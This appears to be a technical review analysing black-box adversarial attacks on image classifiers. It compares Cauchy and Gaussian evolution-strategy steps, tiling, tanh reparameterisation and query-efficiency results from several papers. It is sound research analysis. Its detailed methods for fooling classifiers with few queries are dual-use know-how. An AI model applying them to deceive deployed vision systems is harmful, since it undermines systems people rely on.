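The function's formula helps explain why. Nine tenths of the possible variation in a minimum's value depends on which ten-unit-wide block it is in, and the other tenth depends on its unit cube within that block. A search that makes only short moves can find a better cube within its block but seldom reaches a better block. Long jumps make it easier to reach one, and because the blocks have random values, there is no way to predict which direction is better.

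The advantage was even larger than Schaul and colleagues stated. They reported that in four dimensions, Cauchy steps reached the best 6% of local minima and Gaussian steps the best 22%, but they assumed that the minima's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding the two random parts makes very low values rarer than this assumption implies. By the formula, the average final values of about 0.06 for Cauchy steps and 0.22 for Gaussian steps are within the best 2% and the best 19%.

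In the two-valley test, every search started halfway between the valleys, with 200 runs for each initial step size. The Cauchy version was less sensitive to the initial step size, which helps when the user doesn't know the right scale.

### Up to 1,000 dimensions

*How effective is Cauchy-EDA in high dimensions*, which used test functions with by far the most variables, reached the opposite conclusion. It used an estimation of distribution algorithm (EDA), which selects the best half of a population, fits a distribution to that half, and draws an entirely new population from the distribution. The experiments covered seven functions in 20 to 1,000 dimensions, with three population sizes, 25 runs each and a budget of 10,000 evaluations per variable.

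With up to about 50 variables, Cauchy sampling did better in most cases. Beyond 50 to 100, Gaussian sampling won on every function. These are the average remaining gaps on the Rosenbrock function with a population of 2,000:

| Variables | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23.8 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 56,600 | 339 |
| 100 | 155,000 | 8,040 |
| 200 | 231,000 | $5.4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 1,000 | 5.0 million | $3.8 \times 10^{12}$ |

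The paper explains this by the geometry of random directions described earlier, which makes long steps rapidly less useful as the dimension grows. The Cauchy version still performed poorly when the optimum was moved much further away. The paper also tested an EDA that gives every step in a generation the same length and varies only the direction. In 1,000 dimensions, this version beat both others. Removing the variation in step length helped, as it did in de Nobel and colleagues' experiments on the sphere.

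But the Cauchy version's result in the table looks worse than a gradual loss of efficiency. Its gap of $3.8 \times 10^{12}$ is roughly what a random point in the search box would give, so it had made almost no progress after ten million evaluations. The algorithm discards its parents and fits its next distribution to the offspring, so a few extreme points that the (1+1)-ES would reject can distort the distribution's centre and spread.

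The method also grouped variables that appeared to be correlated into blocks and drew each block from a joint Cauchy distribution, rather than sampling each coordinate separately. A long step therefore usually moved many variables together. In a problem with 1,000 variables and a population of 2,000, a block could contain 134 variables. As the earlier Rastrigin calculation showed, a long jump quickly becomes less useful when it has to be right in several coordinates at once.

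Even the Cauchy version used Gaussian draws for variables that appeared uncorrelated. The algorithm estimated correlations from 100 points and counted those above 0.3 as strong. If all the variables were independent, a given variable would still appear strongly correlated with at least one other about 5% of the time in 20 dimensions and about 90% of the time in 1,000. The share of variables with Cauchy draws may therefore have grown with the dimension, which makes it harder to attribute the crossover to dimension alone.

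The study is strong evidence against unaimed long steps in this kind of algorithm. It is much less informative about a (1+1)-ES that draws each coordinate separately. De Nobel and colleagues' tests are closer to that case, but they cover at most 40 dimensions on the full set of functions and 50 on the sphere.

### Far fewer evaluations per variable

An attack on a classifier differs from all these experiments in the number of evaluations per variable as well as in dimension. De Nobel and colleagues' curves for ten variables extend to 100,000 evaluations, or 10,000 per variable. Yao and Liu allowed between 5,000 and 50,000 per variable on their 30-dimensional functions. Ilyas and colleagues reported an average of 24,780 queries per attack in 2017. If an attack used that many on an image with 268,203 numbers, it would have less than one query for every ten variables. Even with only 2,700 variables,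 it would have about nine queries for each.

With so few queries, the speed of the first improvements matters far more than slow convergence near the minimum. On Yao and Liu's sphere function, the Cauchy version was faster at first, and the Gaussian version overtook it only when the function value had fallen to about 0.001. But the starting points were up to 100 units from the optimum in each variable, and the Cauchy steps were several times as long as the Gaussian ones. A Gaussian search with a larger initial step size might have made the same early progress.

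## Turning an image classifier into a search problem

An evolution strategy searches over numbers that can take any value, but an attacker has to respect a cap on every pixel change and has far fewer queries than there are pixel values. Meunier and colleagues removed the cap from the search by changing the variables, and reduced the number of variables by making blocks of pixels change together.

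### Two ways to respect the cap

In the continuous form of the attack, the altered image is

$$x + \epsilon \tanh(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is now a list of unbounded numbers rather than the change itself. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, so every value of $\tau$ gives a permitted change. The search therefore needs no penalty for leaving the box, which made almost every early Cauchy step fail in the tests by de Nobel and colleagues.

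The curve flattens quickly. The change is 76% of $\epsilon$ at $\tau = 1$, 96% at $\tau = 2$ and 99.5% at $\tau = 3$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the change at $\tau = 2$ is already within half a brightness step of the cap.

It also removes the heavy tail from the image, since draws of 10 and 1,000 produce practically the same pixel change. One entry usually accounts for most of the squared length of a Cauchy step in $\tau$, but no variable can contribute more than epsilon to the image. If the search starts at $\tau = 0$ and takes a Cauchy step with $\sigma = 2$ in 2,700 variables, the largest change accounts for less than 0.1% of the total squared change. The first altered image therefore doesn't fit the usual description of Cauchy steps as a few very long moves and many small ones.

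In the discrete form, every change is exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The search adjusts two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, for each variable, and a softmax turns them into the probability of choosing $+\epsilon$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i} + e^{b_i}}.$$

The average change is then $\epsilon(2p_i - 1) = \epsilon\tanh((a_i - b_i)/2)$, which is the continuous form with $\tau_i = (a_i - b_i)/2$. But each query uses sampled signs, so it always tests a corner of the box, even while the probabilities are still close to one half.

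The drawback is noise, because two queries with the same $a$ and $b$ can return different losses. Suppose $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ by 6 for each of 2,700 variables. Each variable then takes its more likely sign 99.75% of the time, so about 7 of the 2,700 take the other sign in a typical query. A (1+1)-ES that has stored the result of one lucky draw may then reject offspring that are better on average.

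### From 268,203 variables to 2,700

A tile is a square block of pixels that all receive the same change. With 30 tiles per side, a 299-by-299 image has 900 tiles, each just under 10 pixels wide. This gives 2,700 variables if the three colour channels vary separately, or 900 if they vary together.

Meunier and colleagues don't say whether they used separate or joint channels. Separate channels were the convention in closely related work, so 2,700 variables is more likely. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, count the blocks in each channel separately. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, note that an attack called Bandits searches a space about 36 times smaller than the full image, which matches 50 tiles a side with separate channels, or 7,500 variables.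 With joint channels, it would be about 107 times smaller.

Tiling rules out most of the possible changes, including most of the best ones. How much this weakens the attack depends on whether neighbouring pixels should change in the same direction. Suppose the loss is roughly linear in the pixels and each tile variable controls about 99 pixel values. If the gradients within a tile all have the same sign, tiling does not weaken the attack. If their signs are random and their sizes equal, the best tiled change increases the loss only about 8% as much as changing each pixel independently could.

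Moon and colleagues expect neighboring pixels to agree for the usual reason, that natural images have a locally regular structure. Their attack starts with large blocks and splits each into four when it stops making progress. Most of their attacks ended in the early stages, so large blocks were often enough.

Tiling may also make the problem more separable. A network's first layer combines neighbouring pixels, but pixels in the same tile change together, so they can't interfere with each other's search. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels lies entirely inside one 10-by-10 tile at about 64% of positions. But interactions remain across tile borders, between colour channels, and in deeper layers, which combine information from much larger areas.

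### The search in Nevergrad

Meunier and colleagues ran the search with the default settings of Nevergrad, an open-source Python library of optimisers that don't need gradients. Facebook's launch post, *Nevergrad*, describes its "ask-and-tell" design, in which the optimiser proposes a point, the user's program evaluates it and reports the result, and the optimiser proposes another. For an attack, the user's program computes the altered image, queries the classifier and returns minus the loss.

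The 2019 paper gives the usual factors for the doubling version of the one-fifth rule. Facebook's published source code for a later release rounds the factor applied after a failure to 0.84. The step size is then steady at a success rate of 20.1%, so the rounding makes no practical difference. The code also confirms that the Cauchy option draws a separate number for each coordinate.

That later code first queries the starting point itself, which for $\tau = 0$ is the original image. It compares this first loss with a stored value of infinity and counts it as an improvement, so $\sigma$ doubles from 1 to 2 before the first random step. The code also leaves $\sigma$ unchanged after an exact tie, whereas the version described earlier with the one-fifth rule counts a tie as a success. Ties are rare on most test functions, but they can happen often in an attack once tanh is flat.

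### Why good perturbations lie at the corners

A corner of the box is an image in which every variable has changed by the full epsilon, up or down. Moon and colleagues explain why the best change should be there, starting from the linear approximation

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot g,$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the original image. Each pixel value contributes $\delta_i g_i$. To make this as large as possible, $\delta_i$ has to be $+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. This is the change that the fast gradient sign method makes.

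To see what happens when the loss isn't linear, they ran PGD to convergence on a network already trained on adversarial examples. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most pixel changes ended at the cap, and they report similar results on ImageNet. PGD moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, so any pixel whose gradient keeps its sign will reach the cap. For that reason, this isn't an independent test. The result does show that most gradients kept their signs across the box, which the corner argument needs, but it can't rule out a better point inside the box that PGD never visited.

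There is also some theoretical support for untargeted attacks. Many image networks are piecewise linear: their logits are linear functions of the pixels until some internal unit switches on or off. Within one linear piece, the cross-entropy is a convex function of the pixels, so it has no isolated peak there. The argument is weaker for targeted attacks because they minimise a convex function within each piece, and its lowest point can lie well inside the box.

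### Does an optimum at infinity favour Cauchy steps?

tanh only approaches −1 and 1, so a corner of the box corresponds to infinite values of $\tau$. Meunier and colleagues argue that this favours a search whose step size can grow quickly and whose steps have heavy tails.

On a linear function, the one-fifth rule enlarges $\sigma$ equally fast with Cauchy and Gaussian steps. This fast growth might explain why the (1+1)-ES does better than a method that adapts its step size slowly, but not why the (1+1)-ES would do better with one kind of step than the other.

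The search also needs to expand very little, because a value of about 2 or 3 has practically the same effect as an infinite one, and the default step size is already 1 or 2. *How to perform optimization*, Facebook Research's documentation, says that the library's optimisers assume solutions on a scale of about 1 but can find ones far away, which they don't need to do here. With $\sigma = 2$, the first random step puts 46% of the variables within a tenth of the cap if the draws are Gaussian, and 60% if they are Cauchy.

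Both searches therefore get close to a corner almost immediately and use their remaining queries to choose among $2^{2700}$ corners. Any advantage of Cauchy steps must arise mainly during that choice.

### Is the loss separable?

If the loss were exactly linear, it would be a sum with one term per variable and therefore fully separable. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly based their SignHunter attack on this property. It starts with a guess for all the signs and flips them all at once, then flips each half, each quarter and so on, undoing any flip that lowers the loss. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method if the linear approximation is good.

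SignHunter's success is informative because in practice it tests changes of the full epsilon, where the approximation is least reliable. In one test on an ImageNet network trained against adversarial examples, with changes capped at 0.0625, the error rate rose from 27% on unaltered images to 41% after 20 queries and 91% after 1,000. By then the attack had reached blocks of about 520 pixel values, so deciding the signs of a few hundred blocks one at a time was enough to fool the network on most images.

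They also tested how many signs an attack needs to get right. They gave the fast gradient sign method the correct sign for the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients and chose the others at random. Each of three networks still misclassified about 70% of images, although only about 65% of all the signs were correct. An attacker can therefore succeed with a rough solution to the separable problem, and it may do little harm if interactions make many of the remaining signs wrong.

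Moon and colleagues looked at a related property, submodularity, in the choice of which pixels to raise by epsilon while lowering all the others. A function is submodular if the benefit of adding a pixel to the raised set never increases as the set grows. Greedy methods, which always add the most useful pixel next, then come with performance guarantees. The loss doesn't have this property in general, as they show with a loss of two pixels,

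$$\ln(1 + e^{a+b}), \qquad a, b = \pm 1.$$

Raising $b$ from −1 to 1 adds 0.57 to the loss when $a$ is −1, but 1.43 when $a$ is 1.

Even so, the best value of each pixel is 1 whatever the value of the other, so their example is separable. The loss is an increasing function of $a + b$, and because the (1+1)-ES only compares loss values, it would accept the same steps if the loss were $a + b$ itself. A loss that isn't submodular is therefore not necessarily a problem for this method.

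With three or more labels, interactions can change the best sign even if every logit is linear. Suppose that raising both pixels favours "dog" over the true label "cat", while lowering both favours "fox", so that the loss is

$$\ln(1 + e^{a+b} + e^{-a-b}).$$

The loss is 2.14 if both pixels move in the same direction and 1.10 if they move in opposite directions, so the best sign for $a$ is the sign of $b$.

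Curvature inside the network can have the same effect. Let $s_i = \pm 1$ be the sign of variable $i$ and $H_{ij}$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to variables $i$ and $j$. In a second-order approximation, the best $s_i$ for given values of the others is the sign of

$$g_i + \epsilon \sum_{j \ne i} H_{ij}\, s_j.$$

A variable's own curvature, $H_{ii}$, doesn't affect its best sign because $s_i^2$ is always 1. If $|g_i|$ is larger than $\epsilon \sum_{j \ne i} |H_{ij}|$, the other variables can never change the best sign. The loss is therefore closer to separable when $\epsilon$ is small, and variables with large gradients are more likely to be independent of the rest. This fits the loose sense of "partially separable", but the number of tiles that meet the condition for a real classifier has to be measured.

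Another experiment by Moon and colleagues provides the best evidence that interactions between pixels are manageable. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a greedy method that chose one pixel at a time reached losses similar to those of PGD, which uses gradients. A version that could also undo earlier choices did slightly better. These results would be unlikely if the search often got stuck at local optima that it could escape only by changing many pixels together. But PGD is also a local method, so it and the greedy methods may all have missed much better combinations.

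### Counting sign flips

These results suggest another possible reason why Cauchy steps help. Once the variables are far enough from zero that tanh is flat, a step changes the image only where it flips a variable's sign, so its effect depends on how many signs it flips.

Suppose all 2,700 variables are at the same distance $M$ from zero. A variable flips if its step is longer than $M$ and points towards zero. The table shows the expected number of flips per step. (These figures, and the others in the rest of this discussion, are our own calculations, not published results.)

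| $M/\sigma$ | Gaussian | Coordinate-wise Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428 | 675 |
| 2 | 61 | 398 |
| 3 | 4 | 277 |
| 10 | 0 | 86 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.9 |

As $\sigma$ shrinks, the number of signs flipped drops sharply with Gaussian sampling but only roughly in proportion to $\sigma$ with Cauchy sampling. To flip between 1 and 100 signs, a Gaussian search needs $\sigma$ between $M/3.4$ and $M/1.8$, a range of less than 2×. A Cauchy search can use any $\sigma$ between $M/860$ and $M/8.6$, a range of 100×.

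The one-fifth rule can't easily keep $\sigma$ in the narrower range. If $M/\sigma$ is 3, one success raises the expected Gaussian count from about 4 to 180, and one failure lowers it to 0.5. The Cauchy count rises from 277 to 505 after a success or falls to 235 after a failure.

The best number of flips also changes during a run. For a linear loss in which all the variables matter equally, flipping about 180 signs at random gives the largest expected improvement per query when 48% of the signs are wrong. The best number falls to about 35 when 45% are wrong and 9 when 40% are wrong. To follow this change, a Gaussian search has to reduce $\sigma$ by a factor of only 1.8, while a Cauchy search has to reduce it by a factor of 20, which the one-fifth rule can do gradually.

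A wrong step size should therefore harm the Cauchy search less. This is only a hypothesis, and it relies on the artificial assumption that all variables are equally far from zero, which certainly doesn't hold at the start. If the search accepts its first random step from $\tau = 0$, with $\sigma$ doubling from 2 to 4, the next step flips about 950 signs with Gaussian draws and 860 with Cauchy draws, a small difference.

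Cauchy steps can also make early mistakes hard to reverse. A draw may move a variable to a magnitude of 1,000 with the wrong sign, which is farther than a Gaussian search would have moved it. With $\sigma = 4$, the chance that any given step flips the sign back is only about 0.13%.

The treatment of ties also matters. If every variable is so far from zero that tanh rounds to exactly −1 or 1, a step without flips leaves the image and the loss unchanged. A rule that counts ties as successes quickly enlarges the steps until flips return. Under the later Nevergrad rule, a tie leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, and a Gaussian search with $M/\sigma = 10$ would be stuck.

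Running both searches with the damped update could test the hypothesis. In 2,700 dimensions, a success would then raise the Gaussian count only from about 3.6 to 4.2, so damping should help the Gaussian search more than the Cauchy one.

A second test would add spherical Cauchy steps to the comparison. On average they flip as many signs as coordinate-wise steps, but the number varies far more from step to step. At $M/\sigma = 10$, most spherical steps would flip none and about one in ten would flip more than 300, while coordinate-wise steps would nearly always flip between 60 and 110. If the coordinate-wise version does better, its steadier number of flips is a plausible reason. If the two do equally well, the advantage probably comes from trying a wide range of step sizes, with little added by favouring the pixel axes.

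## The 2019 attack experiments and what they show about Cauchy sampling

In their main experiment, Meunier and colleagues ran untargeted attacks against InceptionV3 on 10,000 ImageNet images, with epsilon at 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. They applied several search methods from Nevergrad to the tiled, tanh-transformed problem and compared them with the Bandits and Parsimonious attacks, which had the best published results at the time.

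### The two rival attacks

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) introduce Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, in *Prior Convictions*. They start from NES, an earlier noise-averaging attack, and prove that its estimate is close to the best possible for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. A faster attack therefore has to use such knowledge.

The Bandits attack uses two regularities found in gradients. The gradient changes slowly during an attack, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive steps (1 would mean the same direction), and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Bandits therefore carries an estimate of the gradient from round to round, with one value per tile and colour channel. In each round it shifts the estimate in a random direction and then in the opposite one, tests each version with one query, and adjusts the estimate towards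 the better of the two. It then moves the image a short way along the estimate.

On 10,000 ImageNet images, with the same network, epsilon and query limit as in the 2019 experiment, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying the gradient estimate over from one step to the next reduced this to 11.6%, and adding tiling reduced it to 4.6%. Tiling more than halved the failures of an attack that has no heavy-tailed steps, so it probably contributed to the 2019 results too.

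Parsimonious, the attack by Moon and colleagues, searches the corners of the box directly. Every block of pixels starts at $-\epsilon$, and the attack looks for blocks that raise the loss when they switch to $+\epsilon$. It measures the gain from each block once, ranks the blocks, and re-tests only the top one. If that block's new gain still exceeds the next block's old gain, the attack makes the switch without re-testing the others. This shortcut would be exact if the loss were submodular, because a block's gain could then only shrink as other blocks switched. A second pass reverses any switch that now lowers the loss.

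On ImageNet, the attack starts with 192 blocks, 64 in each colour channel. In Moon and colleagues' own test, the median number of queries was 237, so about half of the successful attacks ended soon after testing each block once.

### The main results

The table gives the main untargeted results of the 2019 paper.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES with Cauchy steps, 30 tiles per side | 95.2% | 60 |
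| (1+1)-ES with Cauchy steps, 50 tiles per side | 97.3% | 63 |
| CMA-ES, 50 tiles per side | 99.2% | 259 |
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 222 |

Bandits did worse than all of these on success rate in Moon and colleagues' test, with 94.9% and a median of 286 queries.

CMA-ES, not the Cauchy search, produced the paper's main result, a 99.2% success rate with an average of 630 queries. The Cauchy search was faster on easy images. With 50 tiles, it had fooled the network on about half of all images after 63 queries, whereas CMA-ES needed 259 queries to reach that point and Parsimonious needed 222.

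Parsimonious and CMA-ES both start slowly by design. Parsimonious tests one block at a time, while the (1+1)-ES changes every tile in every query. CMA-ES evaluates a full population before making its first adjustment. With 50 tiles per side and separate colour channels, there are 7,500 variables. The usual default population for that number is 30, so 63 queries allow only two generations.

The Cauchy search is much slower on the remaining images. Its successful attacks with 50 tiles took 510 queries on average, but the median was 63, so the slower half must have averaged at least 957. An attacker limited to 100 queries per image should probably choose the Cauchy search, while one who can make 10,000 and wants to fool the network on as many images as possible should choose CMA-ES.

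### Why the reported averages mislead

The 2019 paper also includes a plain random search, which draws each candidate independently of earlier ones. It succeeded on only 38% of images, yet it averaged about 550 queries, fewer than the 630 of CMA-ES, because the averages cover only successful attacks. The random search average therefore excludes the 10,000 queries used on each of the other 62% of images.

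An improved attack can look slower because it also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. When Ilyas and colleagues added the running guess to NES, failures fell by almost half, but the average rose from 1,735 to 1,781 queries. On the images on which plain NES also succeeded, the improved attack averaged 1,214 queries. Moon and colleagues therefore report averages over the images on which plain NES succeeded, which they consider fairer. On that measure, Parsimonious needed 376 queries and Bandits 603. But this comparison leaves out the hardest images, where attacks may differ most.

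Another solution is to charge each failure the full budget. If a share $p$ of attacks succeed and those take $\bar q$ queries on average, the average over all images is

$$p\,\bar q + (1-p) \times 10{,}000.$$

This is the number of queries that the attacker actually spends per image, since a failed attack has used its whole budget. For random search, it comes to about 6,400. From Moon and colleagues' figures, it is 861 for Parsimonious, 1,487 for Bandits and 3,303 for NES. (We calculated these averages, and those in the next table, from the published success rates and averages.)

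### Cauchy against Gaussian steps

The paper makes one direct comparison between Cauchy and Gaussian steps in the (1+1)-ES. The table adds CMA-ES for reference.

| Search | Tiles per side | Attack success rate | Average over successes | Average with failures charged 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES, Gaussian | 30 | 87.6% | 581 | 1,749 |
| (1+1)-ES, Cauchy | 30 | 95.2% | 466 | 924 |
| (1+1)-ES, Gaussian | 50 | 92.8% | 661 | 1,333 |
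| (1+1)-ES, Cauchy | 50 | 97.3% | 510 | 766 |
| CMA-ES | 50 | 99.2% | 630 | 705 |

Cauchy steps did better than Gaussian steps. The Gaussian search failed about 2.6 times as often with 30 tiles and 2.7 times as often with 50. The failure rates differ by 7.6 and 4.5 percentage points, and with 10,000 images, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than one point.

Cauchy sampling used fewer queries than Gaussian sampling mostly because it failed less often. With 30 tiles, it used 825 fewer queries per image, and the additional Gaussian failures account for 760 of them. With 50 tiles, it used 567 fewer, and failures account for 450.

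There is no sign that Cauchy sampling helps on easy images. With 30 tiles, the Gaussian search had the lower median, 45 queries against 60, but this doesn't show that it was faster. If the medians cover only successes, as the averages do, the Gaussian search had fooled the network on 43.8% of all images after 45 queries, and the Cauchy search on 47.6% after 60. Both searches could have progressed at the same speed up to that point and still produced these medians.

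So the two kinds of steps may perform similarly at first, but the Gaussian search gets stuck more often later. This fits the hypothesis from the discussion of sign flips that the one-fifth rule can't easily keep a Gaussian search within its narrow range of useful step sizes. Some of the Gaussian failures may be runs that stopped changing the image, which could happen if the 2019 software treated ties as the later release did.

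The pattern also fits the usual argument from separability, which can be tested by comparing the two tile sizes. Going from 30 to 50 tiles per side lowers the share of 3-by-3 filter positions that lie inside one tile from about 64% to about 44%, so smaller tiles should interact more with their neighbours. If the Cauchy advantage depended heavily on separability, it should shrink with the smaller tiles. It hardly changed, since the smaller tiles reduced Gaussian failures by 42% and Cauchy failures by 44%. This test is weak, because it compares only two tile sizes and because interactions in deeper layers could easily matter more than those in the first layer.

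CMA-ES also draws Gaussian steps, yet it failed on only 0.8% of images, compared with 7.2% for the Gaussian (1+1)-ES. For 7,500 variables its covariance matrix has about 28 million entries, and the average successful attack used 630 queries, so its sampling distribution must have stayed nearly round. The difference must therefore come mainly from the population, the averaging of good offspring, or the different step-size rule. Heavy tails are one way to improve the Gaussian (1+1)-ES on this problem, but CMA-ES had a higher success rate than the Cauchy (1+1)-ES.

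### What the comparison leaves open

Meunier and colleagues used Nevergrad's default settings, so they can't have tuned the Cauchy search to the test images. But their comparison therefore covers only one initial step size and one version of the one-fifth rule, and a setting that suits Cauchy steps may not suit Gaussian ones. Moon and colleagues, by contrast, tried several values for each main setting of NES and Bandits before comparing those attacks with their own on CIFAR-10. They also found that Bandits' performance on ImageNet varied noticeably with its settings.

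The damped update is the most obvious omission, since by the earlier calculation it should help a Gaussian search more than a Cauchy one. If a damped Gaussian search matched the Cauchy search, most of the 7.6-point difference would come from an unsuitable update rule.

The paper reports no repeated runs. This matters less for the overall success rates than for individual images, because the search made new random draws for each of thousands of images, and their effects average out. Repeated runs would show whether the failures on particular images were bad luck. If a second attempt with different random numbers often succeeded, a restart after 1,000 queries might remove many of the failures. Images that failed every time would need a better search.

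Meunier and colleagues also did not vary separability or repeat the attack with spherical Cauchy steps, as Hansen and colleagues had done on the Rastrigin function 13 years earlier. The attack results therefore show that coordinate-wise Cauchy steps worked better than Gaussian ones in this set-up, but not that separability was the reason.

### One random pattern is often enough

Meunier and colleagues also tried an attack with no search. They changed each tile by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and queried the classifier once. This random pattern often produced a wrong label, which they present as a newly discovered weakness of deep networks.

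This helps explain the very low medians. The first random step of the (1+1)-ES already puts about half of the variables close to the cap, so the first altered image is much like one of these patterns. The next few queries try variations on it. If one step in five succeeds, a search accepts only about 12 steps in 60 queries, which gives it little chance to adapt to the image. Many of the fast successes therefore need no adaptation, so they provide almost no evidence for choosing between Cauchy and Gaussian steps.

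A linear approximation of the loss doesn't explain why random patterns work so well. Suppose there are 2,700 tile variables and each raises or lowers the loss by one unit. The best pattern would raise the loss by 2,700 units. A random one typically changes it by only $\sqrt{2700} \approx 52$ units, or 1.9% of the maximum, and half the time it lowers the loss.

An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests roughly how much of the maximum linear increase an attack normally needs. They took a single gradient-sign step at the same epsilon, using the correct sign for a random 20% of pixel values and a random sign for the rest. The network misclassified more than 60% of the images. On average, such a step achieves 20% of the maximum linear increase, about ten times as much as the random tile pattern. A random pattern would reach 20% only if the loss depended on as few as about 25 equally important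 tiles.

Some images are so close to a class boundary that a tiny increase is enough, but that probably doesn't explain all the successes. The network is probably also vulnerable to coarse, blocky noise itself, in ways that the gradient at the original image doesn't capture. If so, these successes don't depend on the loss being separable, because the attacker hasn't worked out the right change for even one tile.

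Random search failed on 62% of images even with 10,000 such tries, possibly because its patterns were weaker. If it drew Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1, tanh would bring only about 14% of the variables within a tenth of the cap, whereas the single-pattern attack puts every tile exactly at the cap. In any case, the Cauchy search succeeded on more than twice as many images as random search, so building on earlier queries helps on most images.

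### Targeted attacks

A random pattern may well produce some wrong label, but it is very unlikely to produce a particular one out of 999. A targeted attack therefore has to adapt to the image, and the Cauchy search did much worse than CMA-ES on these attacks. With a limit of 100,000 queries, the Cauchy search succeeded on 83.2% of images and CMA-ES on all of them. CMA-ES needed 6,662 queries on average, about 800 fewer than the best earlier attack. The Cauchy search's failures each used all 100,000 queries, which alone adds 16,800 to its average over all images, more than 2.5 times the entire average for CMA-ES.

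In Moon and colleagues' earlier targeted test, which used the same network, epsilon and query limit, Parsimonious had a success rate of 99.9% and Bandits 92.3%. The Cauchy search's success rate was also well below both of these, although Moon and colleagues chose their own images and target labels.

One possible cause is that an early Cauchy step can send a variable very far in the wrong direction, which is hard to undo. But a first step with $\sigma = 2$ moves only about ten of 7,500 variables by more than 1,000, so this probably explains only part of the shortfall. Another possible cause is that the best targeted change lies well inside the box, while a search with large steps in $\tau$ stays mostly at the corners.

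The shortfall may instead come from accepting or rejecting each change as a whole, regardless of whether the steps are Cauchy. This could be a poor way to search when success requires many coordinated improvements. A targeted run with Gaussian steps would help separate these explanations, but the paper directly compares Gaussian and Cauchy steps only in untargeted attacks.

### A smaller epsilon

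Reducing epsilon to 0.01, which lets each pixel value change by only about 2.5 brightness steps, also removes many of the easy successes. The Cauchy search's untargeted success rate fell to 72.1%, while a stronger attack in the same comparison reached 80.4%. In Moon and colleagues' test at this epsilon, Parsimonious reached 81.3% and Bandits 72.4%, so the Cauchy search was about as successful as Bandits.

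In almost all of these failures, an adversarial example existed but the search did not find it. Moon and colleagues also ran PGD at this epsilon, and it still succeeded on 99.5% of images, even within this much smaller box.

When epsilon is small, the loss should be closer to separable, so any advantage that coordinate-wise Cauchy steps gain from separability should persist or grow, even if both the Cauchy and Gaussian searches succeed less often. The published results can't show whether this happens, because they compare the two kinds of steps only at an epsilon of 0.05.

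### A network trained to resist attacks

The last test used a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. These are far more harmful to a network than random noise, so after such training few attacks should succeed easily. The Cauchy search succeeded on 29.5 to 31.7% of images and Parsimonious on 42%.

Meunier and colleagues also ran a white-box attack as a reference, and it succeeded on 36% of the images. The best white-box attack must succeed on at least 42%, because Parsimonious, a black-box attack, reached that rate and a white-box attacker could run it too. The 36% figure therefore makes the Cauchy search look closer to the limit of what is possible than it is. The white-box attack was probably under-tuned, for example with too few steps or a poor step length.

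In Moon and colleagues' experiment on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the white-box attack, PGD with 20 steps, succeeded on 47.2% of images and the black-box attack, Parsimonious, on 48.0%. A difference that small could easily be chance with 1,000 images, so it gives no reason to doubt their white-box attack. The absolute figures are hard to compare because the two papers may have used different networks, but a six-point lead for the black-box attack is much harder to explain by chance. Parsimonious is therefore the better reference for the 2019 test, and the Cauchy search found only 70 to 75% as many adversarial examples as it did.

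## Later evolutionary and random-search attacks

The 2019 experiments did not settle how much the step-size rule matters, or whether Cauchy steps helped because of their length or because they favour the pixel axes. Several later attacks are relevant to the first question because they adjust their steps differently or not at all. The best evidence on the second question comes from a label-only attack published six months before the 2019 paper.

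### A (1+1)-ES that stops making progress

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three search methods: a (1+1)-ES that used the one-fifth rule, CMA-ES with a population of 25, and NES with a single sample per update. None of them used Cauchy steps. Each method attacked three ImageNet networks with epsilon at 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Each search adjusted 3,072 variables, each controlling one colour channel in a block of 7 by 7 pixels. The table gives the untargeted attack success rates.

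| Network | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |

The (1+1)-ES had the lowest success rate on every network, but its successful attacks took few queries. On InceptionV3 they averaged 114, compared with 528 for NES. An average that low means the last 9,000 queries added at most 8 percentage points to the success rate.

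The Gaussian (1+1)-ES of 2019 did much better on the same kind of network, with the same epsilon and query limit. With 30 tiles per side, it succeeded on 87.6% of images, and its successes took 581 queries on average. The two studies differ by 18 points, more than twice the 7.6 points that Cauchy steps added in 2019, so details of the set-up can matter more than the choice between Gaussian and Cauchy steps.

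One such detail is how the search enforces the cap. Qiu and colleagues clipped each change to the permitted range instead of using tanh, and started from Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1. About 96% of those values lie beyond the cap of 0.05. If the search stored the unclipped values, a variable at 1 would have to move by at least 0.95 before the image changed. Once the step size had fallen to 0.1, Gaussian steps could in practice affect only the 27% of variables closest to zero, and the rest would keep their random starting signs. Cauchy steps would still occasionally be large enough to affect the others. The paper doesn't say whether clipping changed the stored values, so this is only a possible explanation.

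The paper suggests that CMA-ES may have benefited from its population, but leaves confirmation to further work. CMA-ES also adapts its step size, so the result is not evidence against adaptation in general.

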